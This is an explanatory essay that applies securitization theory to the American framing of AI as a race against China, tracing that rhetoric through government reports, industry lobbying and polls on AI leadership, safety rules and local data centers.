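# How Treating AI as a National Security Race Affects Public Trust in the Institutions That Oversee It

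## Securitization, trust and legitimacy

In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), roughly three in four adults called American leadership in artificial intelligence (AI) at least somewhat important. But in Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (March 2026), 71% opposed an AI data center in their area. In ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development*, Daniel Castro, the think tank's president, argues that a country cannot lead in AI while opposing the infrastructure. But the two views are compatible, because someone may want the country to win and still doubt that the officials and companies who invoke the race will deal fairly with the people living beside the project.

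Governments and companies now often justify AI projects with the race argument, the claim that a country must build AI faster because a rival, usually China, will otherwise win. Officials who accept this claim may turn to security mobilization, directing money, land, law and industry to a goal on grounds of national security. In the United States, federal agencies, Congress, the states, the courts and county boards have to check whether the technology is safe, whether a data center will strain the local water supply, and whether companies are telling the truth. Much of that work depends on people believing what these bodies tell them. The question is how the race argument affects that trust.

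### How an issue becomes a security issue

Scholars of international relations call the first part of the process securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. The idea comes from Ole Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), which draws on the philosophy of language. Saying some things is also an act, as when a person makes a promise, places a bet or names a ship. Wæver argues that the word "security" works the same way, because a state representative who applies it to a problem claims a special right to use any means needed to stop that problem.

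Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its fullest form in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. McDonald (2008), in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, points to a shift from the earlier version, in which the utterance largely brought about securitization. In the book, the utterance was only a "securitizing move", and securitization was not complete until an audience consented.

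Securitization theory describes five elements: a speaker, something under threat (the "referent object"), the threat itself, an audience, and exceptional measures. *Securitisation Theory* (Eroukhmanoff, 2018) illustrates them with the response to the Paris attacks of November 2015. President François Hollande (the speaker) told the French people (the audience) that an army of jihadists (the threat) had attacked France because it was a country of liberty (the referent object). France immediately took exceptional measures, imposing border controls and a state of emergency that gave the security forces controversial powers at home. Eroukhmanoff adds that such speeches typically invoke a point of no return, after which failure to solve this one problem would make every other problem irrelevant.

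The race argument has the same parts. The speaker is a president or a company executive, the nation's safety or prosperity is at stake, and the threat is a rival's lead. Possible audiences include legislators, judges, agency staff, voters and county boards. The exceptional measures shorten, bypass or override ordinary procedures, and officials justify them by urgency. The race's finish line is the point of no return. Company executives fit less neatly than presidents because they can frame the issue but can't suspend rules. Eroukhmanoff calls those who shape a security debate without that power "functional actors", a group that also includes the media and think tanks.

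A threat can be real and still be securitized. Eroukhmanoff stresses that scholars who study the securitization of the Paris attacks do not dispute that the attacks happened or that the group behind them exists. They examine how leaders moved from the attacks to war and emergency powers. Similarly, China may be a dangerous competitor in AI, and the race argument may still be a securitizing move. A person can reasonably believe that China is dangerous and that the danger does not justify skipping a hearing.

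Securitization theory leans against treating issues as matters of security. Wæver preferred "desecuritization", the return of an issue to ordinary debate, and McDonald objects that the framework treats security politics as negative from the start. But the definition of securitization does not require the exceptional measures to be harmful or the urgency to be false.

Not all security talk about AI is securitization in the strict sense. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, coded 25 texts from American government bodies, technical organizations and news media and found two styles. The first names an adversary, calls for urgency and supports extraordinary steps. The race argument belongs to this style because a race requires a rival. The second describes conditions that could lead to harm and supports precautions within normal regulation. President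 Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly fits here. Two of the texts fit neither style. The sample is small and hand-picked, so it is better evidence that both styles exist than of how common each one is.

### Audiences that refuse

Securitization fails when the audience rejects the speaker's claim that something is a security threat, and the speaker has then made only a securitizing move. Christina Boswell gives an example in *Migration Control in Europe After 9/11*. She found that the terrorist threat had surprisingly little effect on political debate and practice on migration, although many scholars had assumed that the attacks of September 2001 had turned European migration control into a security matter. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *'Securitization' revisited*, note that the literature has concentrated on successful securitizations, which makes the technique look more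 reliable than it probably is.

Their review also shows that the success of securitization depends heavily on which audience one means. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the British prime minister Tony Blair failed to win over public opinion but won the vote in Parliament. The political scientist Paul Roe used this case to distinguish moral support from a formal mandate, and concluded that only the mandate was indispensable. An official who needs a vote in Congress or a signature at an agency does not have to persuade residents of the county where construction will take place.

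It is hard to tell when an audience has accepted a security argument. The 1998 book requires only that the argument resonate enough to make emergency measures possible, a standard critics have long called vague. One proposal is to treat a change of policy as the sign of acceptance, but Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka object that policies change by degrees. A worse problem for research on trust is that if new powers count as proof that the public agreed, nobody can ask whether officials took those powers without agreement, which is the situation most likely to cause resentment.

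### Security as routine administration

A second group of scholars, known as the Paris School, thinks the emphasis on dramatic speeches is misplaced. In *Security Practices*, Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues (2010) argue that security also operates through the daily routines of professionals such as police officers, border guards and intelligence staff, and through the laws and technologies they use. These professionals need not mention an emergency. Tugba Basaran's example is the airport waiting zone, where the state holds travellers under special rules. The zone looks like an exception to the normal legal order, but governments often create it through ordinary legislation.

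Routines also outlast the emergencies that started them. Balzacq and colleagues argue that when soldiers take on counterterrorism work inside their own country, the deployment rearranges the professions involved and blurs the line between crime and war, so the old arrangement does not simply come back when the crisis ends.

Looking only for declared emergencies would therefore miss much of how AI is securitized. A faster permit category, a standing exemption from review or a rule that keeps a power contract confidential may do more than any speech, and a resident may first learn of it at the county clerk's office. The Paris School also holds that security professionals draw authority from claiming to know the danger better than outsiders do. Often they do know it better, but they are asking for deference from people who cannot check the claim, and those people are unlikely to keep deferring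 if they discover that the professionals were wrong or dishonest.

### Trust, legitimacy and acceptance

Writers on public opinion often conflate trust, legitimacy and acceptance. Trust is the expectation that an institution is competent, honest and concerned with one's interests. Legitimacy is the belief that an institution has the right to decide, even when its decision is unwelcome. Acceptance is willingness to tolerate a project or policy, and it can exist without trust.

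A resident whose county board has approved a data center might distrust the board because she thinks its members hid their dealings with the developer. She might still consider the board legitimate because she thinks elected officials should make zoning decisions, and accept the building because its tax revenue will pay for a school. A poll that asked only about the building would record her as satisfied and miss her distrust. Opposition doesn't necessarily indicate distrust either. Opponents in Gallup's survey spoke mostly of water, energy and pollution, and a person can object to noise without thinking anybody lied.

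The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two grounds for legitimacy. Government for the people rests on the results it delivers ("output"), and government by the people rests on the say that citizens have in its decisions ("input"). Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) added government with the people, which rests on the quality of the process in between ("throughput"), meaning whether officials answer for their decisions, work in the open and listen to those affected.

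These grounds for legitimacy do not substitute for one another equally well. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, report the common view that good results can make up for little participation, and that voters' approval can make up for poor results. Fair procedure cannot make up for poor results or little participation, but bad procedure can cast doubt on both good results and voters' approval. Schmidt and Wood treat trust as a basis for procedural legitimacy, because people have to believe that officials act with integrity and without bias before a process looks fair to them.

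The race argument rests mainly on the promise that the country will stay ahead and avoid the consequences of falling behind. It also relies a little on public support. In *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), RAND interpreted its poll as a sign that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a competitive race. But support for a goal is only weak consent to whatever officials do in its name. Procedure suffers, because officials can cite urgency to shorten hearings and secrecy to withhold files.

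That bargain is risky because citizens have trouble checking whether the promised result ever came. If the rival does not win, nobody can know whether it would have won had the country moved more slowly. Schmidt's scheme is a standard for judging governments, developed mainly for the European Union. It does not prove that citizens withdraw their trust when procedure suffers, which is an empirical question.

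### From argument to distrust

The claim that the race argument damages trust is really a chain of six steps, and some are much easier to observe than others.

| Step | What one can observe | Where the difficulty lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Argument: a speaker presents AI as a race the country must win | Speeches, strategies, advertisements, court filings | Little, since texts have dates and authors |
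| Acceptance: an audience agrees | Polls, votes in a legislature | Audiences differ, and polls often ask about the goal and leave out the measures |
| Powers: officials take exceptional measures | Statutes, orders, permits, waivers | Routine or secret measures leave few public traces |
| Harm or exclusion: people suffer damage or lose their say | Missing hearings, pollution, illness, higher bills | Exclusion shows quickly, but harm may take decades to appear |
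| Backlash: people resist | Lawsuits, protests, election results, blocked projects | Easy to count, hard to tie to one motive |
| Lasting distrust: people stop believing the institution | The same question about the same agency over many years | Other events in those years also move the answers |

Any step in this chain can fail or be skipped. Blair got the mandate without the public's acceptance, and the routines the Paris School describes can produce powers with hardly any argument. Two rival explanations are a more serious problem than these gaps. First, the project itself may do the damage, with the argument adding nothing. A data center that raises electricity bills will anger its neighbors whether officials defended it by citing China or jobs. Second, distrust may help cause the backlash rather than result from it, because people who already distrust the government may reject the race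 argument for that reason.

### What surveys of trust measure

Pollsters usually measure trust in American government by asking how much of the time people think they can trust the government in Washington to do what is right, a question the National Election Study first asked in 1958. In Pew Research Center's *Public Trust in Government* (2025), 17% answered "just about always" (2%) or "most of the time" (15%).

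The survey question about trust in government mixes competence with honesty and covers everything from the president to the weather service, so it cannot show what people think of any one regulator. Answers also seem to depend on who holds power. With a Republican in the White House in 2025, only 9% of Democrats expressed trust, according to the local news report *Public trust in U.S. government falls near record low, Pew finds* (2025), which describes sharp reversals in the two parties' levels of trust from earlier years.

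Results from different pollsters are also hard to compare. Gallup found 71% opposition to local data centers in March 2026, while the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) reports 49% from a survey that ended the same month. The 22-point gap is probably due to differences in the questions, answer options and samples rather than in public opinion. A trend is reliable only when the same pollster repeats the same question.

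The long trend is the biggest trap. The 2024 edition of Pew's *Public Trust in Government* has these shares of Americans trusting Washington always or most of the time:

| Year | Share |
| --- | --- |
| 1958 | 73% |
| 1964 | 77% |
| 1966 | 65% |
| 1968 | 62% |
| 1970 | 54% |
| 1972 | 53% |
| 1974 | 36% |

The early figures are single polls, and Pew Research Center's *Public trust in government near historic lows* (2024) uses a moving average of three surveys, from several polling organizations, only from 1976. But a fall of 41 points in ten years is far too large to be noise. It coincided with the escalation of the Vietnam War, the Watergate scandal and a worsening economy. Government Executive's *Let's play a drinking game* (2026) notes that the later decline has not been limited to Americans or to governments. Threats to national security have not always lowered trust, which reached a three-decade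 high shortly after the attacks of September 2001 and then dropped quickly.

A graph showing that trust in an agency fell after a security project proves very little by itself. Trust in the whole federal government fell by 24 points between 1964 and 1972, so a 20-point drop over those years for an agency that ran such a project could simply reflect the wider decline. Blaming the project requires a comparison, either with a similar agency that never invoked security or between towns beside the project and similar towns farther away. Without such a comparison, testimony and internal records can still show why particular people stopped believing a particular agency, but not how much of the national decline that agency caused.

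## How AI came to be described as a race

American fears of losing an AI race date from July 2017, when China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a national plan for AI. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and set targets for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025 and become the main center of AI innovation by 2030. The council justified the plan partly by noting that developed countries were already treating AI as a way to protect their national security. It also admitted that China lagged in basic theory, high-end chips and skilled researchers.

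American technology and defense circles noticed the Chinese plan at once, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the online publication Transformer. In 2018, less than a year after the plan, Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The article draws on a forthcoming paper by critics of the race argument, so its choice of examples favors their view, but most of the examples come from public testimony, advertisements and filings.

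In 2018, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which delivered its final report in 2021. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, wrote that America was not prepared and "must win the AI competition" with China. They asked for $40 billion for research, which they called a modest down payment and compared with the $10 billion that President Dwight Eisenhower and Congress committed to the Interstate highways in 1956.

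The 15 commissioners included the chief executive of Oracle and senior figures from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that the Microsoft and Google members abstained on two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest. Some commissioners worked for companies that stood to gain from the spending the commission recommended, though the commission may still have been right about China.

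In October 2022 President Joe Biden's administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer traces the policy partly to officials who had worked on AI and security at a few institutions, including the commission. A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and some officials came to believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at every mental task, might arrive soon and suddenly. They thought that if it did, the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage.

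### The race to general AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for this view in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI systems that do research themselves to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He argues that a lead of a year or two could then be as decisive as American technology was against Iraq in 1991, and might let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. He thinks China could catch up by building power plants faster than the United States and by stealing American methods or the finished models. He concludes that "the United States must win".

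Aschenbrenner described what would happen once the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up" to AGI, and did not claim that China was already racing toward it. He wanted a lead partly for safety, because a country two years ahead, unlike one two months ahead, can stop for six months to check whether its systems are under control. After publishing the essays, he started a fund that invests in energy, chip and data center companies. Transformer puts its size at more than $1.5 billion.

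In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), a reference to the wartime project that built the atomic bomb. Funding the program was the top recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members approved. The commission also wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and a top defense priority rating for the goods they need. Axios (2025) noted that both parties were eager to outcompete China at a time when Congress and the new administration planned little regulation of the industry.

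According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI was already using the Manhattan Project comparison in 2017, when he warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions in federal money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

### A different finish line

On January 20, 2025, President Donald Trump took office and revoked Biden's AI order. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivaled some of the best American ones. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, took R1 as proof that the race was close and that Trump had been right to drop rules that held American companies back. In July, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens with the claim that the United States is racing for global dominance in AI.

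By then the administration had changed what winning meant. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and Sacks said the United States would win if the world ran on American technology. This reversed the case for export controls, because under Biden winning had required keeping advanced chips away from China. Nvidia, which makes most of those chips, now argued that America wins by selling its technology abroad, while Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wanted tighter controls. Both companies appealed to the race, so that argument gives the public little help in judging either policy.

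In 2026 the administration still usually described AI as a race. *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (Hass, 2026), a podcast from the Brookings Institution think tank, played recent clips of three officials. Trump said "we are leading China by a lot". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described China as "trailing substantially". Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". These statements are compatible, because a lead can disappear, but a resident who hears that America is far ahead may reasonably ask why there is no time for a public hearing.

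### Adversaries and risks

Other official texts from these years do not describe a race at all. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish two styles of security talk in their 25 texts, a threat grammar built around an adversary and a risk grammar built around precaution. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary", "militarization" and "regulation", and counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. In Biden's 2023 order, "regulation" accounted for 20.3% of the codings and "militarization" for 1.6%. In a report by the National Security Commission on AI (they cite the 2019 interim version), "regulation" accounted for 3.3% and "militarization" for 10.7%, and they counted 696 references to China.

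They sort the main texts as follows:

| Text | Who or what is in danger | Grammar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National Security Commission on AI report | The United States | Threat |
| Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security (2020) | The United States | Threat |
| Aschenbrenner's essays (2024) | The "free world" | Threat |
| Project 2025, a conservative policy agenda (2023) | The United States | Threat |
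| Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction (2023) | Humanity | Threat, with no rival country |
| Biden's executive order (2023) | National security, among other things | Risk |
| Statements by scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (2023–2024) | Humanity | Risk |
| State Department speech on AI (2024) | Nothing in particular | Neither |

The pattern partly reflects who is speaking, since defense bodies look for adversaries and civilian departments look for problems to manage. The party in power may matter too, because most of the threat texts date from Trump's first term and most of the risk texts from Biden's. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call that evidence inconclusive, and one of Trump's orders, on the government's use of AI, leans toward the risk framing.

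The two grammars should affect trust differently because they justify different behavior. Officials who name an adversary can defend secrecy and unchecked action as necessary for survival. They can then accuse an inspector who finds a fault of slowing the country down, and an agency that publishes it of informing the enemy. When such findings are kept secret, the public has to take the government's word. Officials who describe a risk are promising tests, safety margins and reports, and people can see over time whether they deliver them. Biden's order, for example, required the developers of the largest models to report their test results, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare to normal practice in aviation and pharmaceuticals.

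Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that the risk grammar can also create a vague, permanent sense of insecurity and encourage people to police their own behavior. An agency that promises to manage a risk will also take the blame when something goes wrong. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analyzed texts and did not survey readers, so the difference in trust is inferred from what each grammar justifies.

### What companies asked for

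In 2024 California's legislators debated SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but the China argument may not be why. *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion article hostile to the industry that the foreign policy magazine Responsible Statecraft published before the 2024 election, notes that the bill's opponents also made wide use of ordinary economic arguments. In its view, the China argument works best in Washington. Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, has said that policymakers there who favor regulating AI change their position when he brings up China.

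Other companies paid to spread the argument. Meta, Facebook's parent company, funded the American Edge Project, which ran advertisements describing regulation as a gift to China. Responsible Statecraft puts Meta's spending on the group at more than $85 million. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, launched Leading the Future, a political fund that has raised over $100 million. It opposes policies it thinks would help China gain the lead in AI.

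The most detailed record comes from March 2025, when companies told the White House what they wanted in the Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law review article, quotes several of the submissions. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state AI laws could undermine national security. By Transformer's count, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including in its requests for faster data center construction and looser copyright limits on training data. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models.

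Anthropic's submission is a partial exception. It asked the government to remove procedural barriers to deploying AI and warned that energy shortages could push developers overseas, but it also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly for security dangers. The race argument can therefore support more oversight as well as less. However, oversight by security officials working with classified information does little for a resident who wants to know about a gas turbine.

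Companies that sell to the military cited the race when asking for larger budgets. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, although the war in Ukraine and advances in the technology would probably have raised it anyway.

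Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described the general method as an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Many of the people who make the argument probably believe it. Outsiders, however, cannot tell a sincere warning from one made because it is useful, and a regulator who repeats the industry's argument for moving fast will seem to be speaking for the industry.

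### The "Regulation Sacrifice"

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief behind these requests, that a country should drop safety rules to win the AI race and write the rules afterwards, from a position of strength. He asks whether this trade would work if the race were real, without asking whether it is, and he thinks the answer depends on three assumptions.

Abiri disputes three claims behind the race framing. The first is that a lead in AI lasts, but he notes that the measured performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The second is that rules slow companies down a lot, and he replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. The third is that the faster country ends up safer. He expects the reverse, with cheaper disinformation in the near term, then wider access to biological weapons, and eventually AI systems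 that nobody can control.

Some of these replies are stronger than others. The shrinking gap is a good argument against promises of a permanent lead, but Aschenbrenner thinks that even a lead of a few months could matter. Much of the research on whether rules hold back innovation concerns environmental regulation, as Abiri acknowledges, and AI companies may respond differently from car makers.

Aschenbrenner and Abiri disagree mainly about what a country would do with its lead. Aschenbrenner wants the leader to use some of it to work on safety, while Abiri doubts that a country in a race would ever slow down. Events since 2025 fit Abiri's view better. The administration has said that the United States has a large lead, and it has used the race to argue for fewer rules. Aschenbrenner could answer that AI is not yet dangerous enough to justify a pause, and that the choice he had in mind is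 still to come.

### Whether China is in the same race

Critics of the race argument still have to account for real competition. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Party's leadership that AI was a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips. In September 2026 three American agencies, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI, published a joint cybersecurity advisory accusing the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of using distillation to extract restricted capabilities from American models. Distillation is the common technique of training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one.

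The NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese firms have sent millions of requests to American AI models since at least late 2024 in order to distill them, many through proxy services that hid where the users were. The agencies say the Chinese government was likely aware of this, and that distillation made the firms' models much faster and cheaper to develop. If they are right, American companies have a serious complaint, and a lead in AI is hard to protect. But distillation is a way to catch up with a stronger model, so heavy reliance on it suggests that these firms are following the leaders closely. It is weak evidence about whether Beijing wants to reach AGI first.

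Specialists on China dispute the race argument on that second question. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Hass that China's leaders are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled," meaning they take AI very seriously but want it in factories, hospitals and government offices. Transformer collects evidence for this reading. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI, and the five-year plan of March 2026 commits the country only to exploring ways to develop it. The state planning agency compares AI to electricity and the steam engine. The government has also made no coordinated attempt to pool the country's computing power, as a national AGI program would require.

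Some evidence points the other way. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Beijing's internal deliberations are secret, as Abiri points out, so the wording of published plans cannot rule out a quieter effort. The scattered computing power is better evidence, because a large, centralized project would be hard to hide. But it only shows what China was doing by early 2026, and Aschenbrenner claimed that Beijing would change course once it saw what the technology could do.

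R. David Edelman, a former White House official who appeared with Chan, also rejects the simple picture of a race, but he thinks the idea is more deeply rooted in China than in the United States. In his view, American officials mostly use it to justify policies after the fact, while China has a real political and economic drive to catch up. So China may be competing hard without racing toward AGI.

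A race is an emergency that calls for exceptional measures only if it has a point of no return. A race to AGI has one, since the loser might never recover. A contest to sell and deploy AI is more like earlier contests over cars or mobile networks, in which falling behind is expensive but a country can catch up. Officials who doubt that AGI is near still describe AI as a race, with an urgency that their own view of the technology does not support.

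### Beijing's use of the threat

China's government also securitizes AI, meaning it presents AI as a matter of survival. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) concludes from official statements that Beijing does this to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. Long-standing anxiety about technological weakness, the government's concern for its own security, and rivalry among the great powers all encourage this framing. Zeng thinks it helps persuade people at home but could backfire, because an inward-looking, nationalist approach to technology could damage the industry Beijing wants to build.

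Abiri sees China also giving up some rules for speed. In 2023, its regulators dropped a proposed licensing requirement from their rules for generative AI but kept security assessments and strict content controls. Chinese state censorship remains far heavier than anything American companies face.

Each government can use the other's words as evidence of a race. In 2017 the State Council cited other countries' strategies, and in 2021 Schmidt and Work cited China's ambition to overtake the United States. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the opening line of the American Action Plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. Edelman suspects that American restrictions may have strengthened the nationalists in Beijing and so helped cause China's all-out effort to make its own chips, though he adds that we may never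 know.

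## Whether the public accepts the race argument

In polls about the AI race, Americans mostly agree that it is important for the United States to lead in AI. When polls ask whether leading is worth a particular cost, such as looser safety rules or a strained water supply, Americans mostly say no. The few polls that ask who should run or regulate the technology find disagreement.

### Whether leading is important

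In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 adults in its American Life Panel to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10. Most respondents (72%) chose 6 or higher, and 37% of all respondents chose 10. Another 13% chose 5, the midpoint, and 15% chose a lower number.

Worry about China was just as common, with 72% rating their concern about Chinese leadership in AI at 6 or higher. But the two attitudes are not the same. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) analyzed the same survey in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* and found a correlation of 0.56 between the two ratings. People who knew more about AI applications cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China. RAND concludes that the worry comes from a broader view of China as a competitor and has little to do with AI itself. If so, much of the race argument's appeal comes from how people already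 feel about China.

Support for American leadership in AI looks weaker when people choose from worded answers. In June 2026, 43% told Pew Research Center that it was extremely or very important, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too important or not at all important. Among people aged 65 and over, 56% chose one of the top two answers, compared with 26% of those under 30. More of the younger group (36%) said it was not too important or not at all important. Among Republicans, 54% chose one of the top two answers, compared with 34% of Democrats.

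Few Americans believe the administration's claim that the United States is well ahead in AI. In the same Pew survey, 36% thought China was more advanced, 12% thought the United States was, and a third were unsure. This may help the race argument, because people who think the country is behind have more reason to want it to hurry. It is less likely to help the credibility of a president who says that America leads "by a lot".

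Support for leading in AI shrinks when people rate it alongside other goals, even if they don't have to choose between them. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about 8 in 10 wanted the government to treat human control of AI as a very or extremely important priority. About as many said the same of protecting workers, but slightly under half said so of competing with China. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, adds that the parties largely agreed about human control, workers and innovation but differed on competition with other countries.

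### Whether leading is worth the cost

Several pollsters have asked people to weigh AI leadership, speed or new construction against a specific drawback. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, who chaired the national security commission on AI. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* (2025) covers a similar question about rules. TIME reported on a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI.

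Two more polls cover data centers. The Center Square's *Poll* reports a June 2026 survey of 2,585 registered voters, and the Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) reports a survey from May. The Rainey Center is an advocacy group that tests messages for winning voters over to data centers, and it blames much of the opposition on misinformation.

| Poll | The alternative | Chose the alternative | Chose speed, building or beating China |
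| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup with SCSP) | Keep rules for safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% | 9% |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Strict rules for safety and fairness, even if they slow innovation | 62% | 20% |
| AI Policy Institute in TIME, June 2024 | Use the American lead to enforce safety restrictions and testing | 50% | 23% |
| The Center Square, June 2026 | Data centers are not worth the strain on electricity, water and infrastructure | 54% | 29% |
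| Rainey Center, May 2026 | Put local concerns about electricity and water first, even if more data centers go overseas | 48% | 28% |

More people chose the alternative in every case, but the margins range from 20 to 71 points. The largest is for the Gallup question, whose two options do not mention another country. The three polls that mentioned China directly had margins of 20 to 27 points. The questions cover different subjects, so the comparison is rough, but mentioning the rival probably persuades some people.

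The race argument does not seem to win over a majority. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) reports on an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, most of whom preferred stricter rules even if China took the lead. More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, though they were less supportive than Democrats and independents. A year earlier, the firm had found that most voters supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress. Swartz concludes that voters want both safety and the lead, but choose safety when they can have only one.

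A September 2026 Politico poll gives less support to that conclusion. In *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, Goddard (2026) reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down, and perhaps fall behind, to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize the lead. One explanation is that "stricter rules" sound compatible with competing, whereas "slow down" sounds like giving up. If that is right, the race argument works better against a pause than against regulation.

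The race argument also works better for weapons than for local AI infrastructure. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report that 39% of Americans supported developing autonomous weapons that use AI and 48% opposed it. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other nations had built such weapons first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%. A rival's weapon is a direct threat, and building one's own is an obvious response. It is much harder to see how a rival's chatbot justifies a substation in one's own county.

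The Rainey Center told respondents that if the United States did not build enough data centers, companies might build them in other countries, including China. Respondents still put local concerns first by 20 points. Democrats did so by 55% to 22% and independents by 50% to 18%, while Republicans split evenly at 39%. The Center Square found a similar pattern among voters, with Harris voters choosing "not worth the strain" by 63% to 19% and Trump voters by only 44% to 41%.

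The Rainey Center's gap was 10 points in February and 20 in May. With samples of about a thousand, the margin of error on such a change is roughly 7 points or more, so the gap probably did widen, but two polls three months apart can't establish a trend. They also don't show whether the race argument was becoming less persuasive or people had simply heard more about electricity bills. Over the same months, the share of voters who said they were "very aware" of data center construction rose from 37% to 45%.

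In the terms of securitization theory, the public accepted part of the threat from China but not the exceptional measure proposed to counter it. In the May survey, 66% said it was extremely or very important to keep Americans' personal data out of data centers in China and other adversary countries. When the Rainey Center asked voters to rank seven priorities for data center policy, "protecting Americans' personal data from foreign access" came second, and 21% ranked it first. Beating China in the AI race came last, with 10% ranking it first and 36% ranking it last. If voters had answered at random, about 14% would have put it in each position.

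### Two scores for one message

The Rainey Center also tested how well the race argument persuades voters, using two methods whose results appear to disagree. In May, the center read voters eight arguments for data centers and asked after each one whether it made them more or less likely to support construction. One argument, that America would lose the "AI arms race" to China unless it invested in data centers, scored net +30, meaning that the share who said "more likely" exceeded the share who said "less likely" by 30 points. The best-scoring argument, that new data centers bring their own power and recycle their water, scored +37, and the worst scored +24.

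In July the Rainey Center changed its method. For *Jobs Wins the Argument* (2026), it showed 1,017 registered voters nine arguments, two at a time, and had them pick one from each pair. The argument about blue-collar jobs won 65% of its pairings, the one about economic growth won 60%, and the one about the arms race won 40%.

The May scores measure approval of each argument, while the July scores measure preference between arguments. In May, voters heard the arguments one at a time and could approve of all of them. Every argument scored between +24 and +37, so many voters evidently approved of several. In July, voters had to choose one argument from each pair. A voter who found the arms-race argument fairly convincing and the jobs argument slightly more so would have said "more likely" to both in May. In July she would have picked jobs, and her slight preference would have counted as a full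 loss for the arms-race argument. Choices like hers could turn a 5-point difference between the two arguments in May (+35 for jobs, +30 for the arms race) into a 25-point difference in July. The July scores also have to average 50%, so some arguments would have scored badly even if voters had liked all nine.

It is easy to answer "more likely," and people who already supported data centers could do so too, so the +30 does not measure how many people the argument won over. The 40% means that voters usually found another argument more persuasive, not that the race argument put them off. The July method is the better guide to a public debate, in which people hear about jobs, taxes and bills along with China, but the Rainey Center tested only arguments in favor of data centers.

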